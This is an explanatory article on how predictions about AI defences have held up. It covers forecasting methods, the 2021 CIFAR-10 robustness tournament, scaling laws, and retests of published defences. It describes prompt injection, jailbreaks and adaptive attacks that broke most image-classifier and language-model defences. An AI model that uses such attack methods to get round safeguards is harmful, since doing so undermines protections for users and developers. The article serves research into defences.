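# How well forecasts about AI defences have held up

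## What counts as a forecast about a defence, and how to score it

In AI security, a defence is a technique meant to stop an attack on an AI system or to identify AI-generated content. Researchers, companies, professional forecasters and market-research firms have published many predictions about defences, such as that trick prompts would stop working on chatbots by a certain year, or that software would no longer be able to tell fake videos from real ones. Enough of the deadlines have passed to compare the predictions with events. The comparison takes care because people who predict that a defence "will work" often mean different things, and few say beforehand what would prove them wrong.

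The longest-studied defence is the robust image classifier, a program that identifies what a picture shows even after someone has tampered with it. Researchers have known since about 2013 that very slight changes to a picture can make an ordinary classifier misidentify it. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack.

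Language models brought two further problems. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain. Developers respond with refusal training and with filters on requests and replies. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them against its user's wishes. Defences against it train the model to ignore such instructions or limit what it may do after reading untrusted text. (The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses "prompt injection" more widely and calls this case indirect prompt injection.)

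Other defences deal with an AI system's output rather than the system itself. Text detectors use patterns in the wording to estimate whether a machine wrote a passage. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a developer places in AI output so that software can recognise it later. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file about the file's origin and edit history. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or images that show something that did not happen, and deepfake detectors look for traces of the manipulation.

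### Who the attacker is

Whether a defence holds depends on the attacker. A threat model sets out what the defender assumes that attacker knows, can do and wants. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argued that without a threat model, a claimed defence is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They concluded that a fair retest must stay within the threat model. If the designers say that a classifier withstands changes of a certain kind and size, an attack that makes some other kind of change may show that the classifier has little practical value, but it does not break the defence. They also wanted the threat model to assume that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works except replaceable secrets, such as an encryption key.

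*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after a defence has been completely specified, which exploits knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. Researchers tuned existing attacks against earlier defences, so a new defence may stop all of them and still be easy to beat. Random testing won't expose the weakness either, because it doesn't search for failures the way an attacker does. If a system fails one time in a billion, Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

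### Four claims that sound alike

A prediction that somebody will "solve" jailbreaks, or deepfakes, could mean any of these:

- a defence is possible in principle;
- a defence works in tests, often ones that its own designers ran;
- a defence survives determined attackers;
- a defence is in wide use.

A forecaster can be right that a problem will be solved in principle but wrong that companies will deploy the solution. In 2024 davidad (David Dalrymple), a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, said publicly that he expected jailbreaks to be solved by the end of that year. A user of Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions mostly with play money, turned this into a market, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024). The creator limited it to solutions in principle because they doubted that companies would deploy one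 straight away.

The boundary was hard to maintain. One commenter pointed out that a company could ban anyone who attempts a jailbreak, which might keep dangerous answers from getting out without making the model harder to break. Another brought up a hardened model that refused to explain how to grow roses. The creator accepted that a model nobody would want to use should not count, so even the claim that a defence works in principle needed a condition about usefulness.

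It is also easy to confuse a forecast that no defence will exist with a forecast that none will be used. For *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked 22 researchers, most of them in machine-learning security, for the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected in 2025. Jagielski could remember only one who mentioned defences, and took the others' silence as an implicit forecast that nobody would have a bulletproof fix that year. But they could have left defences out either because they believed no such fix would exist or because they believed companies wouldn't install it. The question also asked about the worst outcome, which is unlikely to happen on the best-defended system, so one well-protected product would hardly change anyone's answer.

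The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) records falling success rates for prompt-injection attacks in tests, but adds a caveat about sophisticated attackers. Someone who had predicted progress and someone who had predicted continued vulnerability could both cite it as support.

A mathematical proof would settle what is possible in principle, but NIST notes that there are no information-theoretic security proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers adopt most protections because they seem to work. People therefore use test results to argue about what is possible in principle, which is probably one reason the two get mixed up.

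### Five kinds of evidence

Tournament forecasts are the most clearly defined. The organisers fix the question, the deadline and the resolution criteria (the rules that decide whether a forecast came true), and participants answer with probabilities. A 2021 tournament on AI progress covered defences through one of its four benchmarks, which measured the robust accuracy of image classifiers. Some tournaments have many participants, such as the 169 experts and practised forecasters in the 2022 tournament on existential risk described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Even carefully set questions can lack a clear answer years later. When Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-maker, reviewed AI forecasts it had commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019, 69 of 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, though some of the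 rest had not yet reached their deadlines.

Prediction markets also produce probabilities. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. On an open site, though, anyone can write a question, and few people may trade on it. One Manifold market with seven traders, *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, gave a 22% chance that a leading model with downloadable weights would reliably resist jailbreaks and prompt injection by January 2026, and 83% by January 2030.

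Dated public predictions by experts are looser. The roboticist Rodney Brooks set a high standard with his list of technology predictions, published on 1 January 2018 with dates running to 2050. In his first review, *Predictions scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), he left the original text unedited, typos included, and promised to grade himself every January. Most experts give scorers less information. In Jagielski's poll, Yiming Zhang guessed that prompt injection would do less than $10 million of damage by the end of 2025, and Juliette Pluto predicted that no real-world case of indirect prompt injection would make the news in two major publications. Both predictions are specific enough to mark right or wrong, if someone can find the figures, but neither forecaster attached a probability, so a reader can't tell how confident they were.

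Analyst firms tend to predict that a given share of companies will have adopted or stopped trusting something by a given year. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, listed the reasons why old forecasts reaching ten years or more ahead are hard to grade: imprecise wording, missing data, no stated confidence, and no simple baseline to compare them with. Analysts' predictions have much the same problems over two or three years. For example, scoring a forecast that 30% of firms will "consider" a technology unreliable requires a survey of firms, which usually nobody runs.

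The last kind of evidence is the implied forecast. *Obfuscated Gradients* sets the standard that a strong defence resists future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones. By that standard, a published claim of robustness implies that the defence will survive later tests, though the claim is not strictly a prediction. Such claims are plentiful, but they have no deadline or probability, so they can only be graded by whether the defence held when somebody retested it under the same threat model.

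### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a new defence will last a year, and attackers break it in the fourth month, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecast of 20% would have scored (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by always answering 50%.

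Scoring a forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome rewards forecasters for giving their real estimate. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so shading the number up or down can't help on average. Trading profit lacks this property. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), a trader can raise profit by betting heavily on near-certainties, without predicting any better.

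The second term also makes it easy to score well on some questions. For events that happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who says 5% every time has an expected score of 0.0475, by the formula in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). If nearly every new defence is broken within a year, a forecaster could get a very good average score by always predicting that, without knowing which defences will last.

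In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast 1,499 questions about late 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an average Brier score of 0.134, where lower is better. About 29% of the questions resolved "yes", so giving every question a 29% chance would have scored roughly 0.21.

They also warn that it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. If the true chance is 70%, the formula gives the better forecaster an expected advantage of 0.01 per question, and both forecasters must answer well over 300 independent questions before that advantage reaches twice its standard error. A few Brier scores on defences can therefore show that a forecast missed badly, but they are too few to rank forecasters.

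### Scoring a number

Many forecasts about defences give a quantity, such as a robust accuracy, a detection rate or a year. The useful measure for these is signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome. If forecasters expect 70% robust accuracy and the best model reaches 62%, the error is +8 points, so they overestimated the defence. They underestimate a defence when they expect it to do worse, or arrive later, than it does.

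The sign of the error has to flip when a higher number means a weaker defence. For example, a forecast that attacks will succeed 10% of the time overestimates the defence if they actually succeed 40% of the time. The sign also flips for dates. A forecast that a fix will arrive in 2024 overestimates the defence by two years if the fix arrives in 2026.

A forecaster who is 10 points too high on one question and 10 points too low on the next is inaccurate but has no bias on average, because the signed errors cancel. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), the write-up of Open Philanthropy's review, therefore treats bias and accuracy under separate headings.

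Forecasts about attacks need to be scored separately from forecasts about defences. Someone who predicts a flood of election deepfakes that never comes has overestimated the attack. They have underestimated the defences only if the defences prevented it, and the attackers may not have tried.

### When a detector raises a flag

The false positive rate of a detector is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. For text, researchers can measure it on writing from before capable language models existed, which must be genuine. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses web pages from before 2022, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) uses essays from before the release of ChatGPT.

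The essays also show that a detector's false positive rate depends on its settings and on what is counted. GPTZero's rate was very low at the strict setting and rose by an order of magnitude when the researchers both relaxed the confidence threshold and counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use. It rose again when they counted applicants instead of essays, because each applicant submits several. The researchers could not estimate how many cases the detectors missed, because nobody knows which recent applicants used AI.

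The AUROC (often just AUC) is a common summary of a detector's performance across all its thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A person looking at a flagged item wants to know something else, namely how likely it is to be fake, and that depends on how common fakes are. Take a detector that catches 90% of fakes and has a false positive rate of 1%, and run it on 10,000 items of which 5% are fake. It catches 450 of the 500 fakes and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 genuine items, so about 83% of the flagged items are fake. With other shares of fakes the same detector does much better or much worse:

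| Share of items that are fake | Fakes caught | Genuine items flagged | Flagged items that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) considers a cruder detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. Only about 16% of its flags are correct when 1% of essays are AI-written, compared with 95% when half are. A laboratory test with equal numbers of real and fake items resembles the bottom row of the table, so a forecaster who expects flags to be as reliable in a newsroom or a school, where fakes may be rare, will overestimate the detector.

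### Loose rules and selective memory

Disputes over forecasting questions are also rare, which makes individual disputes hard to predict. Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, examined 529,408 markets on Polymarket, a large real-money site, and found that traders had formally challenged the resolution of 0.31%. A model given only the contract's text and terms ranked the risk of a dispute with an AUC of 0.78. Its average precision was 0.012, far too low to pick out individual cases, but it could still sort markets into riskier and safer groups. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute, and contracts with no identifiable source for the answer had about five times the odds of those that resolve from an automatic feed.

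The rate is probably much higher than 0.31% for questions about AI. Pfau, a researcher on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, guessed in 2024 that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus and two thirds of those on Manifold were ambiguous enough to shift his probability by more than ten points. This is one person's guess, and it covers ambiguous wording rather than formal disputes. For comparison, Bosse and colleagues estimate that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of all its questions.

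Ambiguity can also give a good forecast a bad score. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market on whether US forces would enter Iran. The price fell almost to zero because traders agreed that a rescue operation for an F-15E did not count as entering, but the market then resolved "yes". Those traders got nearly the worst possible Brier score, though they had misjudged how a rule would be read rather than the military events. Questions that look identical can also differ in their small print. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) gives the example of two markets on New York's highest temperature, one using a weather station in Central Park and the other a station at LaGuardia Airport.

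The two Manifold markets on AI defences have looser rules than either of these. The market on solving jailbreaks in principle, which stood at 4% in mid-December 2024, required three respected experts to declare the problem solved, and its creator decided who qualified as an expert. The creator and davidad were both listed as suitable experts, and both held bets on "yes". The market on models that "reliably withstand" attack requires that no research papers show how to break the model, but its criteria also give Linux and Chrome as examples of sufficiently reliable software, even though researchers regularly publish ways to break both. Hardly any model could meet the rule about papers if it were applied strictly, but a merely decent model might qualify if held to the same standard as Linux and Chrome.

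Tighter rules can reduce ambiguity, but a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* observed that the more precisely an author specifies the criteria, the more likely the criteria are to drift from the question people wanted answered. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Polymarket defined an invasion of Venezuela as an offensive meant to establish control over territory, so its market resolved "no" even though American forces had bombed the country and captured its president.

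A track record also depends on who grades the predictions and which ones are included. The futurist Ray Kurzweil judged 102 of his own 108 predictions correct, but *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that outside assessors put his accuracy at 50% at most, with slightly more than a tenth of the predictions impossible to decide. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, took a list of well-known futurists from Wikipedia and found that every one he assessed had a poor record. He had to pick people with decent records from memory, and he warned that this could bias the comparison. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions it graded had overestimated AI progress, but it adds that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, recommends writing forecasts down because people in a fast-moving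 field forget what they once thought impossible and what they thought somebody would easily solve.

The choice of which defences to retest can bias the scoring of implied forecasts. A researcher who breaks a well-known defence can publish the result, but one who tries and fails may have nothing to publish, so a count of published breaks will make defences look weaker than they are. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) partly avoids this bias. The researchers retested thirteen defences and state that they did not choose which evaluations to present based on the results. They also decline to conclude that the underlying techniques are worthless, because they aimed to check whether each defence's original evaluation was good enough to support the claim.

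## Image classifiers under attack: the 2021 forecasts and the results

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and his research group commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best result achieved on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Three benchmarks measured ability in mathematics, specialised knowledge and video recognition. The fourth measured how well image classifiers withstand attacks, so this is one of the few cases where practised forecasters made numerical predictions about an AI defence for specific dates.

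### What the benchmark measures

The test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that each show one of ten things, such as a cat, a ship or a truck. The classifier has to name the thing in each of 10,000 test images after an attacker has had a chance to alter them. The attacker may change every pixel, but may not move any colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. That is about 3% of the range, and people mostly don't notice it. The attacker also has full knowledge of the classifier. Robust accuracy is the share of images for which no permitted change leads the classifier to a wrong answer.

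Nobody can check every permitted change to an image, so researchers attack the classifier and count the images it still classifies correctly. Most use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four automated attacks that need no adjustment for each new model. In *RobustBench*, the main leaderboard for such tests, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this on 50 images. Their model classified 46 correctly before any attack. The first attack changed the answer on 19 of the 46 and the second on one more, which left 26 out of 50, or 52%. A simpler attack on the same images had left 58%. Because a better attack can lower the figure, a published robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one.

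The leaderboard excludes defences that add randomness, run an optimisation each time they classify an image, or give an attacker no gradient to follow (the gradient shows which small changes would increase the model's error). Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make the standard attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust.

Nearly all the leading entries rely on adversarial training. An ordinary classifier learns from clean photographs. In adversarial training, a program first searches for the permitted change to each photograph that does most to mislead the current version of the model, and then adjusts the model to get the altered photograph right. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

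min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ], with no entry of *δ* larger than 8/255

Here *x* is a photograph, *y* its correct label, *f*<sub>*θ*</sub> the classifier with parameters *θ*, and *δ* the attacker's change. *L* measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The inner maximum is the largest *L* the attacker can cause on one photograph, and training adjusts *θ* to keep this maximum small on average. Searching for the maximum usually takes ten steps per photograph, so each round of training needs about nine times as much computation as normal.

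Adversarial training also makes classifiers less accurate on unaltered photographs, an effect the tournament question did not cover. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly. The robust models average 87.5%, and the most robust of them reaches 93.6%, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes on clean images as the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but the robust models still score 7.6 points lower on average than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

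Robust accuracy on this benchmark also covers only one kind of change to an image. In another of Croce and colleagues' demonstrations, an ordinary classifier got 74% of images right after they added heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models got between 22% and 39%. Fog is an unusually bad case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the wider set of distortions that includes fog.

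### The first deadline

Between 60 and 70 people took part in the tournament, which stayed open until the end of September 2021. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four deadlines. Participants gave probability distributions, so their confidence can be checked as well as their central estimates. For June 2022 the results were:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Signed error (points) |
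|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 |

Forecasters overestimated only one of the four results, robust accuracy. It was towards the edge of their distribution, though they had given outcomes in that region a reasonable probability. Their forecasts for MATH and MMLU were much worse, with both results outside the 90% interval. If forecasters set four 90% intervals correctly and the questions are independent, two or more results will fall outside them only about 5% of the time.

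The forecasters' error of 3.8 points was as large as the whole improvement they expected. RobustBench lists a model with 66.56% robust accuracy that dates from March 2021, five months before the tournament opened, so the record didn't rise between the forecast and the deadline. A forecast that repeated the existing record would have been almost exactly right about robustness but very wrong about MATH, where the 2021 record was 6.9%.

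The forecasters still had good reason to expect a rise. The best 2019 model on the leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 59.53%, so the record had risen by 7 points in well under two years. However, most of that gain came from a single model in October 2020, and when progress comes in jumps, ten months can easily pass without one. Researchers kept working on the problem, and a team presenting at a conference in late 2021 reached 66.10%, just short of the record, by training on images from a generative model. Better generated images then produced the next jump, in 2023.

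### Weaknesses of the tournament

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter. One participant recalled, in a comment on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt's (2023) review of the second year's results, that the limit had badly constrained some forecasts. The same person suspected that the site's display of current values had anchored less informed forecasters too low. The width limit is a fair excuse for some of the missed intervals. Another participant gave a 40% chance that, without it, their own 90% interval would have included the MMLU result.

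Neither the limit on the forecasts' width nor anchoring on the record at the time explains the error on robustness. Limiting the width doesn't obviously raise the central estimate, and anchoring would have made the forecasts more accurate, because the record turned out to be the right answer.

A more general worry is low pay, since the average payout was about $20 per person for each question. Steinhardt also paid around $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, for a separate forecast of the MATH record in 2026. Researchers reached 50.3% in 2022, which was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. The better-paid forecasters made the same kind of mistake about MATH, but Steinhardt didn't commission a comparable check on robustness.

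Hypermind's participants may also have been poor at forecasting AI progress. In his 2023 review, which covered only MATH and MMLU, Steinhardt ranked Hypermind below Metaculus, his own forecasts, and both the AI experts and the generalist forecasters in a separate tournament. In July 2022 Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%, and the result was 86.4%. Here the forecasters expected too little progress, but the same pool expected too much on robustness, so a general tendency to be cautious about AI can't explain both errors. Raising all their forecasts to correct for that tendency would have made the robustness forecast worse.

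The contrast between robustness and ability depends more on timing than it appears to in the table, because the MATH result arrived on the day the question resolved. Steinhardt records that it raised the best score from 7% to 50%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, forecasters would have overestimated MATH by about 6 points, more than they overestimated robustness, and two of the four benchmarks would have fallen short of the forecast.

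Later results make it unlikely that the contrast is only an accident of timing. The 2021 forecasts for MATH were 21% for June 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. By June 2023 the best score was 69.6%, nearly 49 points above the forecast for that date and well above the one for 2025, while robust accuracy made no similar gain over its forecasts. Steinhardt found the 2022 results somewhat worrying because they suggested that safety was advancing more slowly than ability. The results are consistent with that, but they are weak evidence for it, because the tournament had only one robustness benchmark and progress on small photographs may be a poor guide to progress on other defences.

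### The record after 2022

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trace the rise in robust accuracy from 44%, for a model that researchers described in 2017, to 71% six years later. With the leaderboard's figures and one later paper, the record runs as follows:

| Date | Best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 44% |
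| 2019 | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 70.69%, then 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |
| 2025 | 74.97% |

The model that reached 70.69% appeared at a conference in July 2023. Forecasters had expected the record to reach 70.4% by the end of June 2022, so they were too optimistic about the defence by about a year at most. On MATH, researchers had come within two points of the 2025 forecast three years early.

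The pace has slowed since the tournament. The record rose by more than 22 points between 2017 and March 2021, but by only a little over 8 in the next four years. A forecast made in 2021 by extending the earlier pace would have put it at about 89% by 2025, which is 14 points too high. Some of the slowdown is expected, because the easier images run out. The gains removed about 40% of the remaining errors in the first period and 25% in the second, a smaller drop than the raw points suggest.

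The figure for 2024 depends on which source is used. In June, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) reported 75.28% in *MeanSparse*. They had taken Bartoldson and colleagues' finished model, which scored 73.71%, and added a step that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. This is meant to block small variations that carry little information about the image but that an attacker can use. RobustBench lists the modified model at only 73.10%, lower than the original model's score. Another model on the leaderboard also scores lower with the step, at 68.94% compared with 71.07% without it.

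Most likely, someone found a better attack. Croce and colleagues aim to record the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, and they invite outside researchers to try adaptive attacks. Amini and colleagues note that no gradient passes through their extra step for values near the average, which was a problem when they considered using the step in training. A missing gradient can also interfere with an attack, and the leaderboard's rules try to exclude this sort of problem. Two years later Bunzel still gave the model's robust accuracy as 75.28%. Resolving a forecasting question by the later, corrected figure of 73.71% instead of the announced one would lower the answer by 1.6 points, or about two fifths of the error in the 2022 forecast.

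The 2025 entry comes from Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used a vision transformer, a design researchers had thought unsuitable for robust classification with so few images, and trained it mostly on generated ones. It scored 74.97% against AutoAttack, the same test on which MeanSparse scored 75.28%, so an adaptive attack might lower this figure too. The risk is probably smaller, since they used ordinary adversarial training and added no step that blocks gradients.

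Bunzel's comparison, published in July 2026, covers 98 models, all from 2018 to 2024. It leaves out Wu and colleagues' model, so it isn't a complete record of the field. The lack of models after 2024 may also mean that fewer people are working on the benchmark or submitting to it. If so, part of the slowdown since 2021 reflects where researchers have put their effort, which is hard to predict from past scores.

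### Forecasts from scaling laws

Researchers have also tried to predict robust accuracy with scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data or the amount of computation. Researchers make a forecast by extending the formula beyond those runs.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10, with different sizes, training methods and amounts of generated data. They sorted the runs into 19 bands by the amount of computation, took the best robust accuracy in each band, and fitted a curve of the form

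accuracy = *C* × (computation)<sup>*α*</sup>

The exponent *α* was 0.01, so ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by 10<sup>0.01</sup>, or about 1.023, which adds less than 2 points for a model at 71%. Going from 71% to 90% would take about 20 billion times the computation. This figure is very sensitive to rounding. If the true exponent were 0.015, the factor would be about 7 million, which is still far more computation than anyone is likely to use to classify small photographs. The formula also has no upper limit, so it must fail before accuracy reaches 100%, and the runs behind it covered only a hundredfold range of computation.

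The researchers concluded that more computation alone was unlikely to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues' results provide a rough test of Debenedetti and colleagues' formula. They trained a small transformer to 71.31%, then a larger one to 74.97% with five times as many passes through the data. Based on their training speeds, the second run took about 16 times as long on the same hardware. The formula predicts a gain of about 2 points for that much extra computation, and the actual gain was 3.7. It underestimated the gain but correctly predicted that large increases in computation would bring only small improvements.

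Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a more detailed law. (The two studies share a co-author, Bhavya Kailkhura, so they are not fully independent.) They trained models with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and varied the quality of the images as well. In its simplest form, for images of perfect quality, their formula is

*L* = *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup> + *E*

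where *L* is the model's loss under attack (a measure of error), *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the model and the dataset grow. *E* is the error that remains however large they get. With lower-quality images, *E* goes up.

The law worked well at short range, accurately predicting the losses of models trained on two sets of images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when fitting it. It also indicated that the previous record-holder was too large for the computation spent on it, and that a smaller model trained on more images would do better. They trained one with the same amount of computation but 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and it reached 71.59% accuracy against the earlier model's 70.69%. Debenedetti and colleagues' formula could not have predicted this gain, because it related accuracy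 only to total computation. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more computation to set the record of 73.71%.

The long-range forecast had robust accuracy rising slowly and levelling off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is at least a hundred million times the computation used in the largest runs behind the forecast. Nobody can test this forecast directly, and a formula that fits the data well can still be badly wrong so far outside their range. The paper presents the plateau as a limit of current methods, which better training algorithms and model designs could change.

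So far, the two scaling-law studies have done better than a simple extension of the 2017–2021 trend would have. But both had the advantage of being written after the stall of 2021 and 2022, and most of their predictions are too vague or too far in the future to be scored like the tournament's.

### Images that people also get wrong

A ceiling of 90% is odd, because the permitted changes are supposed to be too small to affect a person's judgement. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to label the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model had misclassified. On average, they labelled fewer than two thirds correctly. If they had labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the scaling law predicted.

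The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the attack had left no clear picture of what the label named. Some showed nothing recognisable. In about 39% of the invalid images, the altered photograph appeared to show something else, and most participants gave the same wrong answer as the model. In those cases, scoring a classifier against the original label counts a reasonable answer as a mistake.

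The study had only three participants, all from the research team. They saw images altered to fool one particular model. Attacks on more robust models tend to produce changes that fool people too, so the share of invalid images would probably be lower for a weaker classifier. The study also didn't measure how people would do against an attack designed to fool them, and such an attack might push their accuracy below 90%.

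Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The flaw in the benchmark therefore makes classifiers look further from perfect than they are, but the gap between the model and people stays at about 17 points with or without the invalid images.

The invalid images in the benchmark also cannot explain why the 2022 forecast was too high. The forecasters were predicting a score with those images included, and they expected 70.4%, far below the level where the images would make further progress impossible. Researchers passed that score about a year later under the same rules.

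## Robustness claims in research papers and how they fared when retested

Most defences first appear in a paper whose authors both built the defence and chose the attacks used to test it. The robustness figure in such a paper is an implied forecast of how the defence will perform when others test it. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, people other than the designers run the same attacks on every classifier.

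Other researchers test that forecast by obtaining or rebuilding the defended model and running an adaptive attack on it. One successful attack shows that the claim was wrong. If the attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so only a proof can confirm the claim.

### The main retests

By 2017 researchers had mostly failed to make classifiers label altered images correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject such images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten detectors from the first seven papers to take this approach. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know it was there, but none when the attacker did. Evading it took alterations only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier. Five of the ten detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little,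 and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner thought only one was not completely broken. It forced attackers to make changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10 photographs, but people still couldn't see them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, retested every defence accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but offered no proof. This rule left the retesters little choice of target. Nine defences met it, and the retest defeated six completely and one partly. One defence fell from a claimed 80% accuracy under attack to 30%, and another from 46% to 9%. The designers of a third had considered a stronger attack than the ones they ran and dismissed it as "computationally impossible", which comes close to an explicit forecast.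 The retesters carried out an attack of that kind, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

Two claims held up. Adversarial training, the method behind nearly all the CIFAR-10 records, kept a robust accuracy of 47%. A variant of it scored 15% in the retest, against image changes half as large. Its designers had claimed only 16% because they had already tested it against a strong attack.

By 2020, nearly all papers proposing a new defence tested it with an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues checked whether this had made robustness claims reliable. They retested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea, and all were less robust than claimed. For three of them, accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 0.16%, from 48.4%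 to zero, and from 57% to under 5%. For a fourth, it fell from about 57% to 43.9%, hardly better than the 42.5% that the same classifier scored without the defence. The team contacted the designers of all thirteen defences, and everyone who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

Tramèr and colleagues also misjudged one defence. Its designers seemed to have done everything right, and Tramèr's team at first believed it would resist their attacks. When they tested it, the measured robustness of one version fell from 30% to 11% and that of the other from 55% to 37%. Even specialists in breaking defences can expect too much of one after reading a careful evaluation.

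Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve well-known language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the retest, the rate was above 90% for most defences, and the lowest was 71%. For one defence, the rate rose from 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96%. More than 500 people also competed to get past the defences, and between them they succeeded in every scenario. When the researchers compared an automated attack with the human participants on a subset of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time and the people, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time.

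Nasr and colleagues judged that researchers were testing language-model defences less rigorously than they had tested image classifiers a decade earlier. Many papers reuse a fixed list of old attacks, which a defence can learn to block.

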